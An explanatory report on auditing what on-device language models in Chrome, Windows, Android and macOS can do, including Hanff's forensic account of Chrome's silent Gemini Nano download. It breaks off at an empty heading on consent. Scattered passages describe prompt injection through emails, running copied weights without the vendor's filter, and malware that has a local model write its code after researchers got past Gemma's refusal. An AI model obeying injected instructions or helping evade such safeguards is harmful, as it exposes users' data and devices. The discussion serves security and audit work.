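# Capability auditing of language models shipped on user devices

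## On-device language models and their capability surface

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone or computer. The device stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and does the computation on its own chips. A remote service such as ChatGPT instead sends the user's text to a data centre for processing. Google, Apple and Microsoft now ship on-device models with their browsers or operating systems, mostly for small tasks such as summarising a web page or improving the wording of an email.

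A capability audit is an attempt to find out what an on-device language model can do, whatever its maker installed it for. A model installed to rewrite clumsy sentences can usually also answer a factual question, write a short program or pick one action from a list, because its training taught it a great deal about language and the things people write about. These models are small, so some of their answers will be bad. Nobody can tell what else a model can do, or how well, from the label on a rewrite button, and the vendors' documents do not always help. Microsoft acknowledges in its platform card for Phi Silica, the language model built into Windows, that it has released no evaluation metrics for the model.

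### The models on current devices

Chrome's built-in model is Gemini Nano, the smallest member of Google's Gemini family. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a short graphics program to estimate the speed of the computer's graphics chip (GPU), then uses the result to choose between a larger variant, with for instance 4 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 2 billion. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) sets the minimum at 22 GB of free disk space, plus either a GPU with more than 4 GB of its own memory or an ordinary processor with four cores and 16 GB of RAM. Google's help page for ordinary users puts the free space needed at about 20 GB. The installed files take up only about 4 GB, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026).

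Google also supplies Gemini Nano for Android phones. On Pixel phones, app developers can also use a version of the open model Gemma 4 E2B that Google adapted to the phones' Tensor chip (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*).

The current generation of Apple's Foundation Models has two on-device models. Apple says AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. It reserves the larger model for its most capable chips.

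Microsoft has had one model for Windows and another for its Edge browser, and is replacing both with a third. The Windows model, Phi Silica, was first made for Copilot+ PCs, which have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI work, that can do at least 40 trillion operations a second. Microsoft has since extended it to other PCs with a suitable NVIDIA graphics chip, according to the model's transparency note. Edge's built-in model was Phi-4-mini, which has 4 billion parameters (Microsoft, June 2026) and, by Microsoft's requirements, needed a GPU with 5.5 GB of memory. In November 2026, Edge moved to Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion parameters and openly downloadable weights (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Aion also runs on computers without a GPU, which makes it available to far more machines.

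*Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out Microsoft's plan to move Windows apps from Phi Silica to Aion. The move is set for late January 2027, according to *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). Aion has nearly 40% fewer parameters than Phi Silica and accepts nine times as much text. The ninefold increase fits the published limits of about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Phi Silica, equivalent to a few pages, and 32,768 for Aion, enough for a long report.

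In *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft also announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a much bigger model for capable Windows machines, with 14 billion parameters. It is meant to let apps "invoke tools, manage files and orchestrate sub-agents". Because two laptops may hold different weights under the same product name, anyone asking what "the Windows model" can do has to specify the model, the machine and the month.

### The path of a request

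A caller is any program, website or system feature that can send the model a request, such as a mail program whose user selects a paragraph and clicks "Rewrite". Vendors control what can be a caller. Microsoft classes the Phi Silica API as a "limited access feature", so developers need special authorisation to use it. In Chrome, a web page can call the model, but an advertisement or other frame from a different site needs permission from the page.

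The request goes first to the runtime, the software that loads the model, passes it input and handles its output. Edge downloads the runtime separately from the model. For a rewrite, the runtime typically surrounds the user's paragraph with an instruction to rewrite it. It also has to handle text that is too long. Chrome drops the oldest exchanges in a conversation first and never drops the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top. The Windows runtime can compress a long prompt to fit more in on Copilot+ PCs, but not on PCs that run Phi Silica on a GPU. Copilot+ PCs can therefore handle longer documents, even though, as Microsoft notes, the weights are identical in both cases.

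A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the base weights that blocks or changes some inputs or outputs, so it may act on both the request and the answer. The filter around Phi Silica covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Developers can make it stricter or looser for each category, though Microsoft always blocks the most severe content. For an auditor, it matters that one app may therefore get an answer that another does not, and that none of the four categories concerns fraud or malicious code. Apple also puts guardrails around its models, using separate guardrail models for different languages.

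If the request passes, the base weights do most of the computation. They are usually quantized, meaning stored with fewer bits so that the model fits in the device's memory. For example, 3 billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantization introduces rounding errors. Apple reduces their effect with quantization-aware training, which trains the model with rounded weights before release, and Google has published versions of Gemma 4 made the same way. Quantization can change what a model gets right, so test results for a full-precision copy from a public website may not hold for the quantized model on the laptop.

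A base model may be combined with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises it for one task. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter for that layer holds 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the size of *W*. Vendors like adapters because they take few resources to make and ship. Chrome downloads one for its proofreading function and downloads those for other functions only when they are needed. Microsoft (2025) made one to fit Phi Silica to Microsoft Learning Zone, an education app.

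Chrome's model accepts text, images and sound but returns only text. The calling program can specify the form of that text. In one of Google's examples, a program passes in a message about mugs and glazes, asks whether it is about pottery, and permits only the answers "true" and "false". The program can then act on the answer without a person reading it.

Some systems also include tools. In tool calling, the model writes a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. For example, when a user says "turn off the Wi-Fi", the model writes something like `set_wifi(off)`, and the phone's software turns it off. Google has demonstrated this action on the Pixel 10, with all the processing on the phone, and Bonggolto mentions opening Google Maps as another. On Windows, a very small Microsoft model called Mu turns plain requests into function calls in the Settings app, as Microsoft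 (2025) described when it released the feature to testers.

A configuration is one exact combination of weights, adapter, runtime, guardrails, caller, tools and reachable data. The rewrite button in a mail program and a website that sends questions to the same weights are different configurations.

### Ability, available use and actual use

Microsoft's sample code for Phi Silica shows that a feature can be a thin layer over a general model. *Get started with Phi Silica* includes a short program that creates a `LanguageModel` object, sends it the prompt "Provide the molecular formula for glucose" and prints the reply, C6H12O6. A second program passes the same type of object to a summarising function, and the rewriting function works the same way. The model that rewrites a user's paragraph can therefore also answer at least a simple chemistry question.

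A model's ability is whatever its weights can do, regardless of the runtime or guardrails around them. Testers can only assess it through elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best performance on a task by prompting, tools or further training. For example, a model may get a sum wrong when a tester asks for only the answer, but get it right when the tester asks for the steps. The model had the ability in both cases, so a poor result from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

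Available use is what the installed software lets a caller do. Two of Edge's interfaces to the same built-in model differ widely in what they allow. The Rewriter interface, which Microsoft documents for test versions of the browser, gives a website three choices each of tone, length and format, for a total of 27 combinations, all of them kinds of rewriting. The Prompt API accepts any text, so a website can ask for the formula of glucose or for a Python function that sorts a list of names. A website can also use it to have the model choose an action, without Microsoft building a feature for it. The site lists "archive", "reply" and "delete", restricts the output to those words, and has its own code carry out whichever one the model returns.

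The Rewriter gives sites narrower access to the model than the Prompt API does, but it may not confine the model to rewriting. The text a site submits may contain a question or an instruction, so an audit should test whether the model rewrites a question or answers it. Microsoft warns in the transparency note that Phi Silica may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the input override the intended ones, and that filters do not remove the risk.

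Actual use is what the vendor's features do with the model. Chrome's own features include "Help me write", which drafts text, and a background check for scams (9to5Google, 2026). An accurate list of such features can still mislead readers about the model, because it omits what websites may request and what the weights could produce if asked.

Software can add to what a model's weights can do or restrict it, so the capabilities available to callers are not simply a subset of those in the weights. Weights alone cannot switch off a radio, for example, but weights combined with a tool can. A model might be able to summarise a novel, but no caller can get it to do so in one go through a runtime that stops at 3,500 tokens. The available capabilities and the weights can also change independently. When a browser maker opens an existing model to websites, available use grows while the weights stay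 the same. In test versions of Edge in June 2026, a setting replaced Phi-4-mini with Aion while the Rewriter interface stayed the same.

The capability surface of an installed model is everything that callers can get it to do in any available configuration. For the rewriting model, this includes rewriting, as well as the chemistry, the Python and the choice of actions if an interface on the device lets a caller ask for them. Any adapters and tools that a caller can attach also count. The surface depends on the caller. A website can use only what the browser offers. An authorised Windows developer can load their own adapter into Phi Silica, and anyone can download Aion's open weights and run them in a runtime with no filter, although a test of that setup is not quite a test of the installed product.

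### Capability audits and other kinds of test

A privacy audit checks where a model's data goes. Microsoft states that Phi Silica sends no prompts or answers to anyone while it runs, and an auditor could check this by recording the computer's network traffic. Even if the recording fully supported Microsoft's claim, the auditor would still not know whether the model can write a convincing phishing email. Keeping data on the device does not limit the model's ability to write such an email, which does its harm after it leaves the model.

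Security tests look for ways an attacker could get into a system or turn it against its user. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, reports that any website with an ordinary encrypted connection can run Chrome's model "with no consent prompt, no usage indicator, and no rate limit". A capability auditor needs findings like this because they establish part of how the model can be used, but they don't show what a website can do with that access.

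Quality benchmarks are closest to capability audits in method, since both set the model tasks and score the results, but they differ in the choice of tasks and in what counts as success. Apple had people compare answers from AFM 3 Core with answers from the previous model, and they preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. This result is useful to someone deciding whether to update, but it is an average over the kinds of requests Apple expects. A capability auditor mostly wants to know the best the model can do on tasks Apple does not advertise. A model that scores poorly on a summarization benchmark may still write usable code.

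One of the two broad ways to audit a model is black-box testing, in which the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs without access to the weights. For the rewriting model, that could mean submitting 200 chemistry questions through a public interface and grading the replies. Every question passes through the runtime and the guardrails, so a filter may have caused a refusal, and text that exceeded the length limit may have caused a garbled answer. The score therefore measures the performance of the whole configuration, not just the model.

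White-box inspection uses the weights, internal states or code. An auditor might list the adapters on the disk, read the instruction that the runtime puts around a user's paragraph, or record the model's activations while it answers a question about glucose. Normally only the company could do this with a remote service, but an on-device model's files are on the auditor's own machine. The vendor may have encrypted them or used an undocumented format, and even readable weights are a few billion numbers that don't list what the model can do.

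The distinction between the two is not always sharp. Microsoft lets developers train adapters for Phi Silica, so an outsider can try to elicit capabilities through further training without needing direct access to the base weights. For example, they can test whether a model that writes bad code can learn to write good code from a few hundred examples.

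## The same task on a remote service and on a device

Suppose a mail program has a button that summarises an email and suggests a reply. Its developer could have the program send the email to a hosted model, such as one of OpenAI's, or to the model already on the user's computer. The user clicks the same button either way.

A provider that hosts a model on its own servers receives every request and can inspect, count or refuse it. A vendor that ships a model inside a browser or operating system does not receive the requests. It can build filters and quotas into the software, but these run on a machine the vendor does not own.

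| | Hosted model | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the email? | The mail program and the provider | The mail program, and other software with enough access to the device |
| Who identifies the caller? | The provider, by account | The operating system or browser, if anyone |
| Who limits the number of requests? | The provider | The operating system or browser, if it has a quota |
| Who moderates the output? | The provider, on its servers | A local filter, which the app's developer can sometimes adjust |
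| Who logs misuse? | The provider | The app's developer, if anyone |
| Who can withdraw access? | The provider, at once | The user, an employer, the app's developer, or the vendor through an update |
| Who fixes a fault? | The provider, on its servers | The vendor, through an update to each device |

### The hosted request

The mail program sends the email to OpenAI with an API key, a secret code that ties the request to the account of the company that makes the program. OpenAI may know nothing about the person who clicked the button.

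By default, OpenAI stores prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. The mail company can apply for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither. Even then, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material. It may also suspend the arrangement for a customer, with notice, while it investigates a severe risk. A company with zero data retention also becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

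According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its automated safety checks still run for these customers but assess each request separately. Some serious misuse only becomes visible across several requests or accounts. For example, an email about an unpaid tax bill could pass for ordinary correspondence unless it is seen alongside a thousand like it to different pensioners. OpenAI is therefore testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and reports the type and severity of a problem to its staff without showing them the text.

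A provider that finds misuse can disable the account, and the next request fails. Google (2026) disabled the accounts of attackers who had used AI for phishing and malware, and strengthened its Gemini models against misuse.

The provider can repair a remote model just as quickly. Suppose the model reads "03/04" in an email from London as March 4 instead of April 3 and suggests a meeting a month too early. The provider can replace the model or change its instructions, and every mail program will use the corrected version from its next request.

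### The on-device request

On a device, the email goes from the mail program to the runtime without crossing a network, but it may still leak within the machine. According to *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, one large model will have to serve several purposes, and side channels (indirect clues, such as the time a response takes) are likely to reveal something about earlier inputs.

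Platforms differ in how they identify the caller. Microsoft requires a Windows app to have a package identity, a registered name the system recognises it by, in addition to the special authorisation for Phi Silica. Chrome identifies the calling website. According to Apple's *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK*, a user on macOS 27 can type a prompt after the preinstalled command `fm`, or put the command in a script, without an API key.

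Android limits requests more tightly than the other platforms. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, rejects requests from an app that sends too many in a short time or exceeds a daily or other longer-term quota, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. It also serves only the app on the screen, so a mail app cannot process an inbox in the background. TrendAI found no rate limit for websites that call Chrome's model.

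Moderation also happens on the device. Microsoft filters both prompts and responses by default, and Google has an Android error code for requests that fail a "policy check". Chromium asks developers to filter output "where possible". It also requires them to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. This stricter rule matters more for email, because the sender controls most of the input. A prompt injection in an email could, for example, make the suggested reply include a private phone number. Chromium therefore wants users to be able to review generated text before it goes to anyone else, a precaution that also makes sense for a hosted model.

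Since Microsoft receives no prompts from Phi Silica, it leaves logging to the app's developer. Microsoft calls abuse monitoring "essential" but also tells developers not to log prompts and responses without the user's informed consent. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by counting how often the filter blocks something, though the count won't show what people were asking for. The advice also doesn't help when the developer is the one misusing the model.

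Microsoft also advises developers to include a "kill switch" that can quickly turn off an app's use of Phi Silica. Other apps can still use the model. On PCs that run Phi Silica on a GPU, users can remove the model in the Windows settings. Chrome users can turn off its local models, and employers can do so by policy, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Apple reserves the right to restrict or end access to features that use its Foundation Models, for reasons that include unusual volumes and patterns of use. It does not explain how it would detect such patterns in requests that stay on a Mac.

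To correct the misread date, the vendor has to update the model on every device. AICore keeps the Android model up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, and Chrome updates its own. A laptop that is offline keeps suggesting the wrong day until it next connects. An auditor can use this delay by keeping one laptop on the old version and comparing its answers with those of an updated one.

### Visible weights and predictions

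Chromium's developers acknowledge that, even with these local controls, Chrome cannot hide a model's weights or outputs from the people who use the browser. Chrome has to load the weights into the computer's memory to run the model, so a person with full control of the computer can inspect them there. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, receive only the outputs.

The guideline concerns the person at the keyboard and does not entitle a website to read the weights or another site's conversations. Chromium's two main security goals are to stop user information from passing between websites and to prevent attackers from running their own code.

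A vendor can't reliably keep a determined user from the model with a filter or an update. Someone who can read the weights file can usually copy it, and the copy remains when the vendor replaces or deletes the original. If they can also work out the file's format, they can run the copy in a different runtime, without the vendor's filter. Local moderation is still useful against careless or mildly curious users, because an ordinary mail program that uses the official interface has to go through the filter.

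An auditor can use the same access for white-box inspection, without needing the vendor's cooperation.

### Uses that are easier on a device

Local models work offline, so a passenger on a plane can summarise emails that the mail program has already downloaded. On Android, Google promises the same functions without a reliable internet connection.

On-device models also suit confidential text. A lawyer whose client forbids sending documents to outside companies can summarise the documents locally. Microsoft lists such work among Phi Silica's intended uses, though it tells developers not to design apps around health records or financial details without suitable safeguards. Local processing protects only the summarising step. If the lawyer emails a reply that the model suggested, its contents leave the device like those of any other email.

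Nobody charges for each local request, so a laptop that took five seconds per email could summarise about 17,000 in a day for the price of the electricity. Apple's on-device model is always available through `fm`, while its server model has usage limits. 9to5Mac reported in September 2026 that several other features that rely on Apple's servers, including Siri AI, may also face limits, and that Apple would sell increased access.

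Cheap requests make it practical to use a model inside small programs that its vendor doesn't know about. Apple demonstrates this with a script that tidies a folder after a project. The script gives the on-device model a list of file names and asks which files are final versions and which are drafts. It then copies the final versions to a backup folder and moves the drafts to an archive. Apple's engineer chose a language model because the names were too messy for fixed rules. A user could write a similar script to sort or answer emails.

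The free third-party program apfel (2026), first released in March, lets other programs on a Mac call Apple's built-in model through an interface based on OpenAI's. A developer can switch a program written for OpenAI's service to Apple's model by changing the address it sends requests to, and needs no password. Apple has since added a similar function, `fm serve`, to macOS 27.

Apple tries to control such uses through its licences. The legal notice for `fm` forbids people to use Apple's models programmatically "except as expressly permitted". In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether that allowed an app that relied on `fm serve`. Apple (2025) also restricts adapters to purposes that its acceptable use requirements permit, and a contract clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires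 developers to "maintain reasonable guardrails". These rules probably influence companies that want to sell apps to Apple's customers. They do little to restrict someone who runs a private script, because Apple does not see the requests.

### Large models, monitoring and withdrawal

The main technical disadvantage of a device is its limited memory. A model with a trillion weights would take up 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Apple expects its much bigger server model to do better on complex problems. In its sample commands, Apple asks the on-device model for a "basic" pattern in Swift, its programming language, for recognising email addresses, and asks the server model for a "comprehensive" one.

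Small models also struggle with long instructions. In another of Apple's demonstrations, an engineer used three prompts of increasing detail to have the on-device model fill a grocery cart from a customer's past orders. With the most detailed prompt, the model added fewer unwanted items but missed more of the expected ones and produced a high percentage of errors. The engineer noted that such errors can occur when a request reaches the model's length limit. The mail program could have the same problem with a long email thread and a page of instructions about tone.

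Central monitoring is harder on devices because no one sees all the requests. If a fraudster spreads a thousand scam emails across 200 OpenAI accounts, OpenAI has data it could use to connect them. If local models on 200 computers write five emails each, no model provider has that data. Mail companies and victims may still notice the emails, but only after the models have written them. Microsoft acknowledged that making Phi Silica available on more PCs created an "increased misuse surface", since a larger group of users is more likely to include some with harmful aims.

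Providers that monitor hosted models cannot count on catching every abuser. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers use middlemen and automatic registration to get anonymous access to these models, and move from one account to another. Each new account gives the provider another chance to catch them.

The lack of monitoring also makes it difficult to withdraw access selectively. OpenAI can close one fraudster's account without affecting anyone else, but a vendor that does not know which devices a fraudster is using would have to restrict the on-device model for all its users, including the passenger on the plane and the lawyer with the confidential documents. This makes withdrawal hard to justify for anything short of a serious fault.

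### Malicious software and models already on the device

Attackers who break into a computer often misuse legitimate programs already on it, because security software might recognise tools they installed themselves. This practice is known as living off the land. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) argue that an on-device language model could be misused in the same way. Malware could arrive without some of its code and have the model write it there, leaving a scanner less to recognise beforehand.

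The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a basic demonstration with Gemma 3, an open model that people download and install themselves. The demonstration supports their claim about local models in general, but they did not test a model that came with a browser or operating system. In 2025, the security company Dreadnode also built a working prototype of malware that used a local model. Clark noted in *Import AI 432* that most computers at the time had neither a suitable model nor a powerful enough chip.

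Such an attacker can only use the model on the computer, which may be too weak for the task or may refuse it. Gemma refused an openly malicious request in the Oak Ridge tests, although the researchers later got around the refusal. Oesch and colleagues conclude that organisations should treat a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests as a security feature of the computers it runs on.

They also recommend logging and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, raising an alarm at unusual volumes or times of use, and limiting the model to the tools it needs. Users who don't need code should be able to switch off code generation. Some of these measures would reduce the advantages of a local model. If an employer collects every prompt in a central log, the lawyer's documents are no longer private to the laptop. But malicious software with enough access could delete a log kept on the laptop.

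### The added risk of pre-installation

One could object that attackers have little use for a preinstalled model, because it is small and they can call a better one over the internet or bring their own. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET first identified, called a remote Gemini model to help it operate the phone, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. An attacker could also bring a model such as Aion, whose public weights would take up only about 1.15 GB at 4 bits each, or one that someone has modified to never refuse a request.

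The objection is strong when people misuse their own computers. A fraudster who wants help with phishing emails can already download a capable open model or pay for access to a hosted one. A preinstalled model saves some effort, and perhaps leads a few people to try fraud who would not have bothered otherwise, but it gives them nothing they could not get elsewhere.

The argument that an attacker could use another model instead is weaker when malicious software runs on someone else's computer. A remote model requires an internet connection and usually an account that the provider can close. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google had disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, although its operators had designed it so that they could replace its access keys. Malware that brings its own model doesn't need an account, but it has to download a gigabyte or more, which might attract attention,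 and the victim's computer may be unable to run the model. A preinstalled model requires neither the account nor the download, and the vendor has already checked that the hardware can run it. Its activity may also look normal because legitimate apps use it too.

A pre-installed model neither helps an attacker get into the computer nor gives malicious software new permissions. It can suggest which file to open, but the software can open the file only if it already has access. Android's quotas and Microsoft's authorisation requirement further limit how such software can use the model, at least through the official interfaces. Websites differ because they can call Chrome's model without installing anything.

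The added risk therefore depends on how many devices have the model, which programs can call it and how well it does harmful tasks. The number of devices has changed since Clark wrote, now that Aion runs on computers without a GPU. To investigate how well the installed model does harmful tasks, an auditor can give the same tasks to it and to a freely downloadable model of similar size. If the installed model does no better, pre-installation has made an existing ability easier to reach and harder to notice. If it does better, perhaps because of an adapter or tool unavailable elsewhere, the vendor has also given attackers access to a new ability.

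## Finding the model that Chrome installed

Before testing an on-device model, an auditor has to confirm that it is on the device and identify its version. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, did this for Chrome in the spring of 2026, more or less by accident. He published his evidence on May 4 on his blog, That Privacy Guy, in a post titled *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. The post is mainly about consent, but capability auditors can also use his method because it doesn't require Google's cooperation.

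Google publicly announced in 2024 that it would build Gemini Nano into desktop Chrome, and it began rolling out features that used the model with version 126 (Hamilton, 2026, *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs*). Most of the announcements were for developers. In February 2025, Steiner told a developer exactly where to find the weights file on a Mac (Steiner, 2025, *Checking storage use*). Hanff added evidence that Chrome could install the model even when nobody was using the browser.

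### An unattended browser

Chrome stores each user's settings and data in a profile. On April 23 Hanff created a new profile for an automated privacy survey of 100 websites. For each site, a program opened a page, spent five minutes recording what happened, and closed Chrome. It never used the address bar or the menus, and no person typed or clicked anything in the profile. By April 29 the profile contained about 4 GB of Gemini Nano weights, which Hanff noticed while clearing up his files.

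He then looked for records of how they got there, and found four.

**The file-system log.** macOS keeps a log, `.fseventsd`, of files that programs create, change or delete. Its entries remain after the files are gone. It is the only one of the four records that Google's software did not write, and Hanff points out that Chrome cannot edit it. According to the log, Chrome created a folder named `OptGuideOnDeviceModel` at 16:38:54 on April 24. At 16:47:22 it was unpacking three downloads: the model, a list of revoked security certificates and some routine browser data. At 16:53:22, 14 minutes and 28 seconds after creating the first folder, it moved the weights to their final folder. The temporary folders had the prefix that Chrome uses, not the one that Google's separate updater uses, so the browser itself did the unpacking.

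The total may be off by a few minutes. Entries in this kind of log normally have no timestamps, so investigators date each one by its log file. Hanff gives one time for each of three log files. He also calls the day a Tuesday, but April 24 was a Friday. Neither problem casts doubt on his main finding.

Chrome records its state in a file called `Local State`. Hanff's copy listed the model's version as 2025.8.8.1141, which is also the name of the folder in the macOS log. It showed that Chrome had measured the Mac's graphics memory (36 GB) and put the computer in "performance class" 6. It also listed one attempt to validate the model, with the result code 2. Hanff concludes that Chrome had run the model, but he does not explain the code, so it is unclear whether the attempt succeeded.

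**Feature flags** let Google turn on parts of Chrome for some users without releasing a new version. In Hanff's profile, `OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload` was on, which explains how a download could start without the user doing anything. `ShowOnDeviceAiSettings`, which displays the on-device AI controls in Chrome's settings, was also on. Both flags depended on the same rollout. Hanff argues that the download therefore began before a user could have refused it, but the flags don't establish that order. They may have taken effect together, in which case a very attentive user could have found the setting before the download began.

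Google's updater logs show that it downloaded a 7 MB control file for the on-device model on April 20, three days before the profile existed. Hanff says Chrome uses this file to locate the weights, then downloads them by itself. The logs do not cover that 4 GB download. Hanff would have needed a recording of the computer's network traffic to document it.

### What arrived with the weights

Hanff's records also list several smaller items. He does not describe most of them, so some of the functions below are inferences from their names.

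| Item | Probable function |
|---|---|
| `weights.bin` | Gemini Nano's weights, about 4 GB |
| `manifest.json` | Description of the package |
| `verified_contents.json` | Data for checking that nobody has altered the files |
| `on_device_model_execution_config.pb` | Settings for running the model |
| `adapter_cache.bin` and `encoder_cache.bin` | Prepared data that saves Chrome from repeating work |
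| Models 40, 49, 51 and 59 | Checks on the safety of text, and routing of prompts |

The four numbered models are easy to miss because Chrome registers them in a different place, `optimization_guide_model_store`. The name comes from a part of Chrome that, according to Chromium's *Optimization Guide*, handles machine-learning models sent by a Google service. Hanff found no trace of the four in the profile before the weights arrived. He does not say which check text and which route prompts.

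An auditor who listed only `weights.bin` would miss other files that can affect what the installed model does for a caller. The text-safety model is a guardrail, and if Google replaced it with a stricter one, Chrome might refuse requests that it had answered the day before, even though `weights.bin` had not changed. The execution configuration could matter just as much if it contains the instructions that Chrome puts around a user's text. An auditor may be able to read this file, because the ending `.pb` usually indicates a protocol buffer, a compact data format developed by Google. Chromium's public code for the Optimization Guide has a folder that appears to hold the definitions needed to decode such files.

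The two caches appear only in the final folder, not among the files that Chrome unpacked, so Chrome probably generated them on the Mac. An adapter cache does not prove that an adapter was installed.

The parts can also differ in age. Google says that Chrome checks for a new base model when it starts, but checks daily for adapters and other supplementary resources. An inventory should therefore list a date or version for each part.

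### Google's account of the download

According to Google's developer documentation, last updated on November 12, 2026, the first download usually starts when a website or other program calls a function that needs the model, such as `Summarizer.create()`. In new profiles where Chrome's scam detection is active, a call to `availability()`, which only checks whether the model is ready, can also start the download.

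Websites had been opened in Hanff's day-old profile, so one of them might have made such a call. He does not report checking for this. The file's arrival time would not identify the website. Google says that a download continues after the tab that triggered it closes, and can resume after a restart if the user reopens the browser within 30 days.

The name of the background-download flag suggests another explanation, that Chrome downloaded the model without a website's involvement. In June, Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* described a proposed change to Chromium's code. The change would allow Chrome to wait for evidence that a person uses its AI features before downloading the model in the background. The older code, which had no such condition, would remain. Google's developer documentation does not mention this kind of background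 download, so either the documentation is incomplete or Google has stopped downloading the model this way.

Windows Report also wrote that the download had started automatically on every eligible device. Other journalists had mixed results. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported that its reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop soon after an update to Chrome 148. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reported that the German publication found the file on none of the Chrome 148 systems it tested.

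These results are consistent with Hanff's records, since a gradual rollout or the hardware requirements could explain the difference, but they show that a single computer is weak evidence about the rest. Google does not publish the number of devices that received the model. Hanff's middle estimate of 500 million is an illustration based on a guess that about 15% of Chrome users would receive it.

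### Deleting the model

Hanff, citing reports from Windows users, wrote that Chrome downloads the model again if a user deletes it. An Engadget reporter deleted the model's folder on a Mac, and the file returned several minutes later. Android Authority reported that it returned when the user restarted the browser. According to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026), Google now confirms on its help page that deleting the files by hand does not prevent future downloads.

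This is consistent with the developer documentation. Its statement that "Chrome does not automatically re-download the model" after a removal is about removals by Chrome itself. Chrome deletes the model if the disk is getting full, if an employer's policy disables it, or if the user or device has gone 30 days without meeting other conditions, which can include recent use. It may do so even while the model is working on a prompt. A program then has to call a `create()` function to bring the model back. An auditor who finds no weights file therefore cannot conclude that the computer never had one.

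The dependable way to remove the model is to turn off the "On-device AI" switch in Chrome's settings. In January 2026 the switch was available in Canary, an experimental version of the browser, according to ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection*. Google told Engadget that it had begun rolling the switch out in February and that a disabled model "will no longer download or update". Kerns adds that turning the switch off removes the models already installed.

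Hanff had written that users could stop the downloads only by changing Chrome's experimental flags, using tools meant for employers, or uninstalling the browser. Engadget pointed out that he had overlooked the switch. It was probably available in his own profile, since the flag that displays it was on. But he was right about users who had not yet received the switch. heise online could not find it on its test systems in May, and Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported on May 8 that many users still did not have it.

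### The "AI Mode" button

Hanff reported that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome 147's address bar sends whatever the user types to a larger model on Google's servers, not to the 4 GB language model on the user's computer. Someone who had just found the local model might well assume that the button used it. Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* is consistent with Hanff's report, describing AI Mode as a function of Google Search that people can open from the address bar.

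The features that do use Gemini Nano are less prominent. Hanff found drafting help, page summaries, suggestions for grouping tabs and a "smart paste" function, mostly in right-click menus. A user could therefore have the model for months and click the AI button every day without knowingly using the model.

An auditor can find out which features depend on the local model by switching it off and trying each one. Features that need the model should stop working, according to the guide *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*. Some other AI features may still run, according to Google's support page as quoted by Thurrott. Repeating the test with the model on and the internet disconnected also helps. AI Mode should then fail, while a feature that runs entirely on the computer should keep working. A feature that can use either a local or a remote model might keep working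 in both tests, so the auditor would also need to record its network traffic.

Chrome's own labels are a poor substitute for such tests, because they aren't evidence of what Chrome transmits. In a later post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff compared two versions of the text beside the "On-device AI" switch. The older one said that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers", and the newer one left those words out. He thought the old claim might have been false, Google might be planning to change how the model worked, or its lawyers might have become cautious. According to Ground News' *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Isn't New*, Google said that the new text explained more clearly how the developer interfaces worked and that processing still took place on the device. This is plausible, because a website that calls the model receives its answer and can send that answer anywhere, including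 to Google if Google runs the site.

### The consent dispute

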